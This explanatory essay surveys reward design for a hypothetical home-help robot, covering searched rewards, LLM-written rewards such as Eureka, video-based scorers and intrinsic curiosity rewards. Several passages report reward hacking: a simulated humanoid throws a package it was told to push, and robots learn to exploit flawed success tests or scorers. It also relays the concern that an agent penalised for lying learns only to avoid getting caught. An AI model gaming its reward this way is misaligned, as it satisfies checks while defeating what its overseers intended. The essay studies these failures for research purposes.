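The calculation in step 3 can't cover the thousands of updates in a lifetime, so a second network estimates the remaining task reward.

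In one grid world, the agent had 200 attempts in each lifetime to reach a hidden goal. The network learned on its own to reward the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and then for going straight back there. Two standard curiosity bonuses tended to keep the agent exploring after it had found the goal. In another world, a good object and a bad one swapped values every 250 attempts. The network also learned on its own to penalise the agent's current choice a few attempts before each swap, which made the agent's behaviour less fixed and helped it adapt.

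These rewards also helped agents unlike those in training, including agents with reversed controls, added diagonal moves or a different learning algorithm. They transferred because the network scored what happened to the agent, not which action it took. RL², a method that transfers a learned policy instead of a reward, performed better when nothing changed because its agents were competent from the start, but it did poorly with reversed controls.

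Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing what to do and knowing how to do it. A company could reuse a learned reward in a new robot with different arms, but the robot would still have to learn to use them. The experiments were all in grid worlds and tested the same kinds of tasks used in training. The experiments are good evidence that a reward can carry over to a new body, but they don't show that it can carry over to tasks outside the training distribution.

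### What the designers still have to anticipate

Designers who search for a reward function still have to anticipate tasks. They no longer have to write a reward for each chore, but they must supply P, which describes the homes, and F, which scores a robot's life in one of them.

Choosing one reward function for many environments is easier in some ways. The search in the boxes world required knowing that food came in boxes, but not where any agent's boxes would be. Similarly, a company may know a lot about homes in general and very little about the next customer's. F can also depend on things the robot cannot observe, as Sorg notes of the designer's objective. It could include whether the family would buy another robot.

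But mistakes in P can be hard to notice. If none of the simulated homes has a freshly varnished floor, nothing in the search favors a reward that protects one. Inverse reward design would at least leave the robot uncertain about the varnish, whereas the basic search produces a single reward, with no indication of what the simulations left out.

F is harder still, because a simulation would have to include families and predict what they would think of the robot. Sorg's dissertation assumes that designers understand their own preferences, but acknowledges that they often don't. A designer might reward a self-driving car for arriving and penalise it for crashing, then find it driving on the hard shoulder because nobody had ruled that out. A search would not correct this, because it would look for the reward that best achieved the flawed objective.

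### Agents with goals their designers don't share

The approach also deliberately gives the agent goals that differ from the designer's and can even be the opposite. In another of Sorg's simulated worlds, an agent could eat worms where it found them or carry one to a pond and use it to catch a fish. The designer valued a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04, but the agent took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish.

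| Length of the agent's life | Best internal reward |
|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 steps | A little for worms, nothing for fish |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 steps | A lot for worms, a heavy penalty for fish |
| 26,000 steps or more | A lot for fish, a heavy penalty for worms |

In the middle range of lifetimes, the agent could learn to fish but lacked the time to make up for the worms it missed while learning. The penalty therefore served the designer well, as long as the designer was right about how long the agent would live. A home-help robot whose reward suited a two-year lease might go on avoiding the most valuable chores if a family kept it for ten years.

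The best reward also depends on the agent. When the fishing agent took more random actions, fishing was harder to learn and was worth rewarding only in longer lives. If the company improved its robots' memory or planning, it might have to search for the best reward again.

The approach can be defended on the grounds that the search selects rewards by their results. A robot rewarded for neglected actions might turn on the gas hob because it hadn't done so lately. If the simulated homes had gas hobs and F counted fires, the search would reject that reward. Giving the robot a goal that differs from the designers' is therefore harmless as long as P and F are accurate. When they aren't, a capable robot will pursue a goal that nobody wanted for its own sake. Singh and colleagues still endorse the textbook advice that designers should use the reward to specify what they want, not how to achieve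 it, except when the reward comes from an extensive search.

### Whether reward design should be a field of its own

Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, argues that researchers put nearly all their effort into how to maximise rewards and very little into what the rewards should be. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might spend only a few paragraphs on the choice. Yet a small change to the reward can have a huge effect. A program that becomes superhuman at Othello when winning earns +1 would become superhuman at losing if the signs were swapped. Byrnes thinks researchers may one day build reinforcement learning agents with general intelligence, and claims that agents given the wrong reward would not care whether people lived or died.

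Finding the right reward is difficult partly because a reward can depend only on what is detected. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is therefore the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. As a starting point, Byrnes suggests studying the human brain, whose built-in rewards lead people to be compassionate and follow norms at least some of the time. A companion post, *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. These instincts are reasonable evidence about people, who grow up among others of roughly equal power, but weaker evidence about a machine far more capable than those around it. Such a machine would need to be compassionate and follow norms more reliably than people do.

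One respondent to the posts objected to Byrnes's opening comparison, in which a person learns to drive in about a week while self-driving cars have taken experts fifteen years and billions of dollars. The respondent pointed out that roads, signs and cars have been redesigned over a century to suit human drivers, and that learners have watched people drive since childhood. Another respondent concluded that these advantages, along with what evolution built into human vision and movement, explain most of the gap. This is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't affect the main argument, which is about what a capable agent would want, not how fast it would learn.

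Someone else asked how the proposal related to existing work, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's behaviour. The reply was that the proposed field includes that work, along with curiosity and reward shaping. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* already covers the question of when an agent that maximises one reward will behave well by the standard of another, which is close to the question Sorg and colleagues asked about their bird. One respondent proposed a simple risk-averse reward, arguing that it would be easy to verify. Others doubted that any single number could be safe for a very capable system to maximise.

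The critics are right that the field partly exists, since Singh, Lewis and Barto were already comparing reward functions by their results in 2009. But their fitness function was the number of meals an agent ate. None of these experiments required a fitness function that represented human welfare, and Byrnes is right that finding one is the harder problem.

Byrnes also distinguishes designing a reward, which has to be runnable code, from describing what should motivate an AI, which people usually do in words. Byrnes asks why anyone who could turn the description into perfect code would keep a reward function. One respondent pointed out that developers of language models already connect the two by writing down the principles they want a model to follow and having a second language model turn them into a reward.

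## Stating the task in words when it arises

Designers who search for a reward must still describe the homes and score the robot's life in them before it ships. They could avoid much of that work by building a robot that understands language and letting each family say what it wants. If a family says "water the plants", the robot does so, even if the designers didn't foresee that task.

The robot could act on that sentence in several ways. A general model could move the arms straight away, using skills it already has. A language model could write a reward function for watering, which the robot would learn to maximise in simulation. Or a video model could score the robot's attempts, and the robot could use the scores as its reward. Direct action fails if the model lacks the skill, practice fails if the written reward is wrong, and scoring fails if the video model misjudges the attempts.

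### Carrying out the instruction directly

A robot that acts directly needs a wide range of skills before anyone gives it instructions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning camera images and instructions into movements, which the company tested on more than 200 tasks. The success rates below come from a Chinese press report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

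| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The model also controlled the arms and hands of humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the line needed, and succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose the number of trials. The result is also weak evidence about newly stated tasks, because the model had a few weeks of further training.

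Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test closer to the family's situation. General-purpose language models, which normally write text and code, controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, such as a new melody to play.

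OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing the melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The models did much worse at household chores, with only five dishes ending up in the dishwasher across all models in 90 attempts, and no attempt ending with any laundry in the washing machine.

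These failures may not last long. In Ember-0, a test run by the robotics company XDOF, a real two-armed robot tries 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%, according to another Chinese report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and reports that the best system now completes 43% of the tasks at least four times in five, up from 25% three months earlier. Two general language models beat every model designed for robots in its overall ranking.

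Results also depend on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive the joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, adds that language models are slow between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems. It predicts that engineers will overcome both limits and that any robot will become a tool that a general model can use. A slow model can already do well when nothing around it moves. Williams (2026) describes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. By the fifth attempt, the painting was very good.

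Designers need less foresight when an agent acts directly on a task stated in words than when they must write rewards or choose demonstrations for each task. But no model learned to load a dishwasher reliably from five practice attempts and a file of notes, so a robot that lacks a skill may need far more practice and a reward to practise with.

### Having a language model write the reward

The best-known method for this is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built around OpenAI's GPT-4. They kept Singh and colleagues' idea of searching for the reward with the best result on a fitness function F, but in Eureka a language model writes each candidate as a short program:

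1. The language model receives a description of the task in words and the simulator's source code without any reward. The code lists the quantities a reward can use, such as the positions of the fingertips.
2. The language model writes 16 different reward functions.
3. A reinforcement-learning program trains a separate policy with each reward function that runs without errors.
4. The fitness function F scores every trained policy.
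5. The language model receives the best reward function, along with a record of how F and each part of the reward changed during training. It writes 16 revised versions.
6. After five rounds, the search returns the reward function with the highest score.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, generating up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 reward functions, each with its own training run.

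One of their examples is a hand that has to turn an object. An early reward added the distance between the nearest fingertip and the object, so the hand earned more by moving away. A revised version replaced the distance d with exp(−10d), which is highest when a finger touches the object. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin penalty

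Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The comparison was demanding because the experts had designed the tasks and because the training settings suited their rewards. Eureka also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen through a series of progressively harder tasks.

But somebody still has to supply F. On the 20 two-handed tasks, F was a benchmark test that returned 1 for success and 0 for failure. A robot can rarely learn from such a sparse signal alone, so Eureka turns a usable test of success into a reward the robot can learn from. When the family asks the robot to "water the plants", nobody has written F for that task.

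Most successors improve the search and keep the fitness measure. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and prompts the language model to try something new, to make the best reward more stable, or to combine two good ones. The paper compares this method with Eureka and another successor, RF-Agent, using the same language model for all three. In the table, a score of 0 matches training on the success signal alone, and 1 matches training on the human experts' reward.

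| Method | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

More than half of R2E's total comes from one task, opening a cabinet, on which the experts' reward worked very badly. On the other five, the newer methods are better by a smaller margin. Luck also matters in these searches. *MLREF* (2026), which reuses parts of earlier rewards, runs its whole search three times and keeps the best result. A family whose robot ran the search once might do worse.

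### Success by the wrong means

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when F checks only the result. They told a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead. The success test counted this as a success because it checked only where the package ended up.

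Their own system, RDA, replaces the numerical feedback with a review of the videos. It splits the instruction into subtasks, and GPT-5 judges from each video how well the robot did every one. In one round, the humanoid leaned its chest on the box to push it. The review noticed that the hands were barely touching the box, so the next reward function included

bilateral contact = min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

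and multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by this number. A robot pushing with only one hand, or only its chest, now earned nothing for moving the box. The box was already reaching the target every time when the humanoid's alignment score, which measured how closely it followed the instruction, was only 0.30 out of 1. Later rounds raised the score to 0.68.

Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for alignment and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka succeeded slightly more often. On twelve simpler tabletop tasks, their alignment scores were much closer, at 0.95 and 0.87. The comparison is weakened by its use of GPT-4.1 to score alignment, since that model comes from the same developer as GPT-5, which guided the search, and may share its mistakes. Still, throwing the package is clearly not what the instruction asked for, and Lee and colleagues noticed the throwing by looking at behaviour,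 which Eureka's feedback leaves out.

Researchers have also tried having the language model write F itself. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, warn that a user's description of a task can conflict with an expert's success test. For the description "make humanoids stand up", for example, the test might be whether the torso is above a certain height, which a humanoid could briefly pass by jumping. They have a language model reconcile the description and the test, or write the test if none exists.

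Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, derive all the performance measures from a written description of the system and the task. Their rewards did as well as Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so finding a good one took many runs. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) adapts Eureka's loop for GPT-6 Astra, which builds its own simulated task and evaluator and selects the better reward.

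These methods need only the family's sentence to start, but they remove an independent check on how the language model interprets it. If the model takes "water the plants" to mean "make the soil wet", it may write both a reward and a test for wet soil, and the robot will pass while overwatering the cactus.

Practice also takes a lot of time and computation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a method that needs less of both, in which the language model rewrites the robot's control program after each attempt, without any reinforcement learning. It adapts faster than reinforcement learning but performs worse on tasks that benefit from long training. Eureka-style training also needs a simulator that includes the family's watering can and shelves. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes RoboGen, which generates its own tasks, scenes and training signals, so a language model might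 supply much of the simulator too.

### Scoring attempts from video

A robot that practises in a real kitchen has no simulator to report where every object is. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, could watch a video of each attempt and judge whether the robot did what the family asked. Google already offers a model that judges success and failure from raw video and can detect a spill or a slip during the task (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

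*RoboReward* (2026) measured how accurate such scores are. It gave 22 models a task description and a video of a robot's attempt, and asked for a progress score from 1 to 5. The table shows how far some models' scores were, on average, from the correct ones.

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B, trained for this purpose | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 |
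| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.943 |

If all five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2 points. The best models did much better, but with an error of two-thirds of a point they could easily confuse a nearly finished task with a finished one. Google had trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to judge progress, yet it ranked eleventh. The winner was not the best on every part of the test. The test dates from January 2026, so newer models may well do better.

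*TOPReward* (2026) gets a score without any training for the task by using the probability that the model assigns to the task being complete, instead of asking the model to write a number. Calculating this probability for longer and longer portions of a video gives a curve of progress. The method tracked progress on 130 real tasks with several kinds of robot arm.

A rising curve does not prove that a scorer is measuring progress, though. In a video of someone successfully watering plants, progress and elapsed time increase together, so a scorer that had learned only to recognise later moments would look accurate. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing on failures, pauses and attempts that go backwards, as well as on unfamiliar tasks.

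Even a fairly accurate scorer rewards many failures while the robot is still bad at the task. Suppose the robot waters the plants properly in 2% of its early attempts, and the scorer correctly judges 95% of successes and 95% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, it rewards 19 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures, so 72% of the rewards go to failures.

The robot can still learn from this if the mistakes are random, because a proper attempt earns a reward 95% of the time and a bad one only 5%. It is worse if the scorer makes the same mistake every time. If the scorer mistakes wet leaves for watered plants, the robot may learn only to wet the leaves, because that always earns a reward. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of over-optimisation in language models. A scorer has more chances to make such mistakes in an unfamiliar home.

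### What an instruction leaves unsaid

An instruction, like a contract, leaves things unstated. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* gives the example of a robot cooking dinner, which has to know what counts as spicy locally, whether there is a rice cooker on a high shelf, and that Aunt Barbara is coming and can't eat gluten or dairy. For its plant-watering task, Artificial Analysis had to decide what would count as success. It required that every pot receive at least 60 ml and that no more than 20% of the water spill, but the instruction to water every plant contained neither number. The 60 ml minimum might not suit a real home, where one pot could hold a cactus that needs no water for a month and another an artificial plant.

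Supporters of stating tasks in words can reply that current models fill in much of this themselves. They have learned from text that cactuses need little water, and they can often recognise a plastic fern in a picture. The reply is strong because this kind of shared knowledge fills the gaps in contracts between people. The reward function for boxes had no term for the vase, but a general model told to carry boxes already has some information about vases.

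Researchers have begun to test such knowledge in robots. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether models recognise that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a later test of whether a model refuses unsafe commands and points out impossible ones. Google also tested whether models resist dangerous instructions disguised as ordinary ones. 智东西 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model.

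But general knowledge does not include Aunt Barbara's diet. The family has to mention it, or the robot has to ask and remember, and neither will happen if nobody realises that the robot needs to know. For example, nobody may think to tell the robot that a neighbour watered the plants that morning.

How much the model's knowledge helps also depends on how the robot uses it. A model that acts directly can take the cactus into account as it reaches for the watering can. A reward program protects the cactus only if the language model included it in the code, and a learner that maximises the reward will exploit whatever the code omits. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 wrote the rewards for both methods, and the humanoid trained with Eureka still threw the package, even though the instruction said to push it. Acting directly can also fail, because models trained on demonstrations sometimes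 make a familiar movement when the instruction calls for a different one.

### Practice when nobody has asked for anything

A robot that only follows instructions will not practise while the house is empty, so it may not have improved at assembling a cot by the time the family needs one. In Artificial Analysis' test, the models practised because the testers had already told them the task and given them five attempts.

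One answer is that robots don't need to practise at home, because their developers will keep improving the models. Success on Ember-0 doubled in two months without any household robot practising. Such improvements may be enough for general skills like gripping a plate, but they help less with a dishwasher whose lower rack sticks unless lifted slightly, because only a robot that has used that dishwasher can find this out.

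The family could also tell the robot to practise whatever they are likely to ask for. A language model can turn that into a list of chores, much as RoboGen proposes tasks for itself, and some developmental roboticists use language models to turn a user's wishes into drives that remain active between requests. The robot still has to divide its time. After failing to load the dishwasher for an hour, it could keep trying, switch to folding towels or give up on both. The instruction doesn't determine which it should do, and a score for success gives no guidance while every attempt fails, so the robot needs some measure of whether it is still learning.

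## Rewarding learning itself: novelty, surprise and progress

A robot alone in an empty house can still measure how well it predicts and controls its surroundings. Intrinsic motivation uses such a measurement as a reward.

The term comes from psychology, where people are intrinsically motivated when they do something for its own sake. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn against confusing "intrinsic" with "internal". A child who does maths homework hoping to get a dream job has an internal motive, but it is extrinsic because the job is separate from the homework. A child who does it because the problems are fun is intrinsically motivated. Every reward the home-help robot receives comes from inside it, so whether a reward is intrinsic must depend on what it measures.

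### Five rewards and what they need

| Reward | Formula | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | min over m in M of d(s, m) | Features that describe a state s, a memory M of past states, and a measure of distance d |
| Surprise | ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² | Features, and a program that learns to predict the next state s′ as ŝ′ |
| Learning progress | E_before − E_now | The same, plus a rule for grouping similar situations and a time span |
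| Competence gain | C_now(g) − C_before(g) | A source of goals g, a test of success and a time span |
| Empowerment | max over p(a) of I(A; S′) | A set of actions, a way to tell outcomes apart and a number of steps to look ahead |

Novelty is the distance between the current state and the most similar state in memory. Suppose the robot records a mug's position on the worktop as two coordinates in centimetres, and remembers the mug at (0, 0) and (30, 40). Moving it to (30, 45) earns a reward of 5, and moving it to (90, 120) earns 100. Other versions count how often the robot has visited each state and reward it for reaching rarely visited ones.

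Surprise is the gap between what an agent predicted and what happened. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) points out that researchers often confuse it with novelty. An agent can detect novelty just by checking its memory, but to detect surprise it must make a prediction and compare it with what happened. If a familiar phone rings at three in the morning, the sound is surprising but not novel.

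Learning progress is the fall in the average prediction error, E, from one period to the next. Competence gain is the rise over the same periods in C, the rate at which the robot succeeds at a goal. If the robot opens a drawer in 4 of its first 20 attempts and 11 of the next 20, it earns a competence reward of 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. The robot can also make learning progress without gaining competence, since it might learn to predict perfectly that a jammed drawer will stay shut but never open it.

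Empowerment measures how much the robot's choice of action can influence what it later senses. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the later readings carry about the action, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the information for a state s as

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | s, a)

where H is uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain the next state is, and the second is how uncertain it remains once the action is known. A robot that can open any one of four drawers has four possible outcomes, or 2 bits, and knowing the action removes all the uncertainty, so its empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. In front of a television showing random dots, the next picture is highly uncertain, but knowing the robot's action doesn't help to predict it, so the two terms cancel and empowerment is zero.

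The four drawers still give the robot 2 bits of empowerment after it has mastered them. Baldassarre puts empowerment in a separate class because it measures the surroundings and the available actions, while the other measures usually track what the robot has learned. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) similarly describes empowerment as a search for places the agent can control rather than for observations that improve its model of the world.

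### The television and the drawer

Suppose the home-help robot spends two periods predicting what it will see at a bare wall, a television full of noise and a drawer.

| | Error, first period | Error, second period | Surprise reward now | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Television noise | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Drawer | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

A robot that maximises surprise will keep watching a television showing random noise, because it can never learn to predict the noise. If it maximises learning progress instead, it will practise with a drawer until its predictions stop improving, then look for something else.

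Researchers call this the noisy television problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) models the next observation as a learnable part plus random noise, and distinguishes a television that is already on from one the agent switches on. Anything else the robot cannot predict can have the same effect. A robot that seeks prediction errors might repeatedly run into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take precise knowledge of the robot's body and the wall.

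Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early researcher on artificial curiosity, proposed both rewards in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) recounts that he first rewarded the error and then, in a second paper, the model's improvement. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) proposes a related reward, information gain, which is the expected surprise minus the part that no model could remove.

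Progress is harder to measure than surprise. If the robot compares its latest error with the one before, it earns 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 by turning from the television to the wall, over three times what it earned at the drawer, even though it has learned nothing. It has to compare errors on the same experience or on similar ones. Schmidhuber's method measures the error on one event just before and just after the model learns from it. Another method sorts experiences into groups and follows the error within each group.

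The robot can also mistake chance for learning. Suppose single prediction errors at the television are roughly normally distributed around 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If each period contains only one prediction, the error will fall by more than 0.25 from one period to the next about 28% of the time, even though the robot has learned nothing. If the robot averages 25 predictions per period, this happens less than 0.2% of the time, but the robot takes longer to notice real progress, or that it has stopped.

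### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, tested a progress reward on a Sony AIBO robot dog. They put it on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could knock with a leg. The robot could turn its head, crouch and bite, or bash with a leg, and five numbers set the direction and force of these movements. Three yes-or-no sensors detected a toy in view, something in its mouth and something swinging in front of it. The robot had to learn to predict the sensor readings from its movements.

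The method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works as follows:

1. The robot stores each experience, meaning what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. When a group of experiences grows too large, the program splits it in two so that the outcomes within each half are as alike as possible.
3. Each group has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
4. The program averages about 25 recent errors in the group and subtracts this from the same average 15 predictions earlier. The difference is the group's learning progress.
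5. The robot considers several possible actions and chooses the one with the highest expected progress.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began by acting at random. It then spent a while just looking around, before biting in every direction and later bashing in every direction. Next it moved its gaze around one of the toys, then bit the toy that it could bite, and finally learned to bash the other one. Looking takes two of the five numbers, biting three and bashing four, so the robot took up the activities in order of increasing complexity, although nobody had specified that biting or bashing was worth learning.

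Each experiment took most of a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues trained a simulation on several thousand of the robot's actions and ran it 200 times. Every simulated robot reached a period of frequent successful bites, and 78% reached one of successful bashes. Only 34% of runs showed the full sequence, in which the robot looked first and made aimless attempts before well-aimed ones. They consider this high given how many orders were possible, but a designer who needs skills in a particular order cannot rely on a progress reward to produce it.

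The set-up helped the robot a lot. Printed tags made the toys easy to see, and the robot waited after each action until everything had stopped moving, so no action affected the next attempt. The robot also maximised only the progress it expected from its next action, whereas a home-help robot might have to clear a worktop before it could practise anything interesting there.

### Curiosity without a task reward

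The largest early test used surprise as the reward, rather than progress. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents learned to score well in many games without ever receiving the game score.

Much of this is due to how the games are designed. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more varied and harder to predict as the ball knocks them out. In many games, dying sends the player back to a familiar, predictable start, so an agent that seeks surprise tries to stay alive. Game designers also reward players for reaching new places, and a surprise reward has much the same effect. Housework is different because a family still wants towels folded after folding them has stopped surprising the agent.

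The researchers also compared ways of describing the screen to the predictor. Features from a network with fixed random weights were good enough for many games, but learned features carried over better to new levels of Super Mario Bros. To learn these features, they trained a network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. The features therefore tended to keep only what the agent could affect, and would leave out a television across the room that its actions couldn't change.

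Burda and colleagues then put a television in a maze and gave the agent a remote control that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents consistently reached the end of the maze after long enough training. The learned features offer little protection here because the agent's own action changes the picture.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Hou and colleagues made learning progress a practical reward for large neural networks. One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this predicted old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the first network has learned nothing.

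One of their tests used a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent could also take an action that froze the car and returned random readings. The table shows what share of 100 combinations of position and speed the agent visited.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
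| Novelty, as distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Surprise, with features that track the agent's own actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

In a maze with a wall of flickering pixels, or with random pictures that appeared whenever the agent stood idle, agents rewarded for learning progress explored more of the maze than those given any rival reward. Their exploration also fell the least when noise was added. However, their lead over agents rewarded for disagreement was smaller than the variation between their own five runs, and without noise, four rival rewards all produced more exploration. Baldassarre describes progress signals as noisy and slow to adjust, which could plausibly explain the weaker result without noise.

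Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, tested surprise as a reward on simulated robot arms. An arm moved in front of a camera while a network learned to compress and rebuild the pictures. The baseline rewarded visual novelty, meaning pictures that the network rebuilt badly. Adding a reward for movements whose results the robot predicted badly cut the final error in rebuilding unseen pictures by 6.8%. But large movements change the picture most and so produce the largest prediction errors, which biased the arm towards big swings. Rewarding only error above the usual level for that position and movement increased the reduction to 14.5%. The main test scene contained no objects, so the improvement was in rebuilding pictures of the robot's own arm.

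Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They put 24 intrinsic rewards into the same learning program and let each agent explore without a task. Each agent built a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, so the agent can practise in it without moving. They then measured how useful each model was for tasks.

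Curiosity rewards, which include surprise, disagreement and learning progress, did best overall, but no single reward was best everywhere. Simple versions often did as well as elaborate ones. When the agents could sense their own joints directly, several rewards produced models good enough to match an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools that the agents saw only as images, the best reward reached 51% of the performance of an agent trained on the task, before any training aimed at that task.

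With practice, the results in Craftax were much better. The best reward there, Never Give Up, multiplies novelty within the current attempt by novelty over the agent's whole life. After 500,000 steps of practice at the task, the agent that had explored with this reward scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score. But the first agent had already explored for 5 million steps, so it used more experience in total. Exploring first is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise be idle, as it might be in an empty house, or if one period of exploration helps with many tasks.

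Rewards based on competence, including empowerment, did badly when agents had only images as input. Keller and colleagues suspect that mutual information is too hard to estimate from so many pixels. A robot rewarded for its exact empowerment would ignore the television, but a robot with a camera has to estimate its empowerment.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* suggests that a reward for learning progress makes a separate novelty reward unnecessary, because a model can keep improving only if it keeps encountering something new. Never Give Up gives some reason to doubt this, because adding short-term novelty to an existing long-term measure raised the average gain over nine settings from 20.1% to 23.8%. However, the long-term measure was not learning progress, so this result does not test the suggestion directly.

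### Whether these rewards are independent of tasks

*Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes such rewards as not requiring advance knowledge of particular tasks, and Oudeyer and colleagues call intrinsic motivation the core of a system for "task-independent learning". The five formulas support this, since none includes a term for a specific object such as a kettle or a towel. But a designer has to choose each formula's inputs, and those choices affect what the robot learns.

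The AIBO's three sensors, for example, registered only seeing, biting and bashing, so the robot could make progress only at those and could not have become interested in the colour of the toys. Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledge that what offers the most progress depends on the robot's sensors, movements, features and prediction method as well as on its surroundings.

The time span over which a robot measures progress matters in the same way. If it compares this minute's errors with the previous minute's, it will detect progress with the drawer but hardly any in predicting when the family comes home, which might take weeks to learn.

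The choice between errors and their logarithms can change what the robot does in ways the engineer may not have intended. Suppose the error at the wall had halved from 0.02 to 0.01, perhaps because the robot had learned how the light changes, while the error at the drawer fell from 0.60 to 0.35. Subtracting the errors gives a reward of 0.01 for the wall and 0.25 for the drawer. Subtracting their logarithms, as in Hou and colleagues' method, gives ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.69 for the wall and only ln(0.60/0.35) = 0.54 for the drawer, so the robot goes back to the wall.

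A deeper objection comes from the evolutionary account of reward, in which hunger and curiosity differ only in how directly they lead to offspring. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, concludes from this account that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. He also infers that the best reward depends on the tasks at which the agent should excel, and doubts that one principle can cover all of intrinsic motivation. Keller and colleagues found that no reward was best everywhere, as we would expect if he is right.

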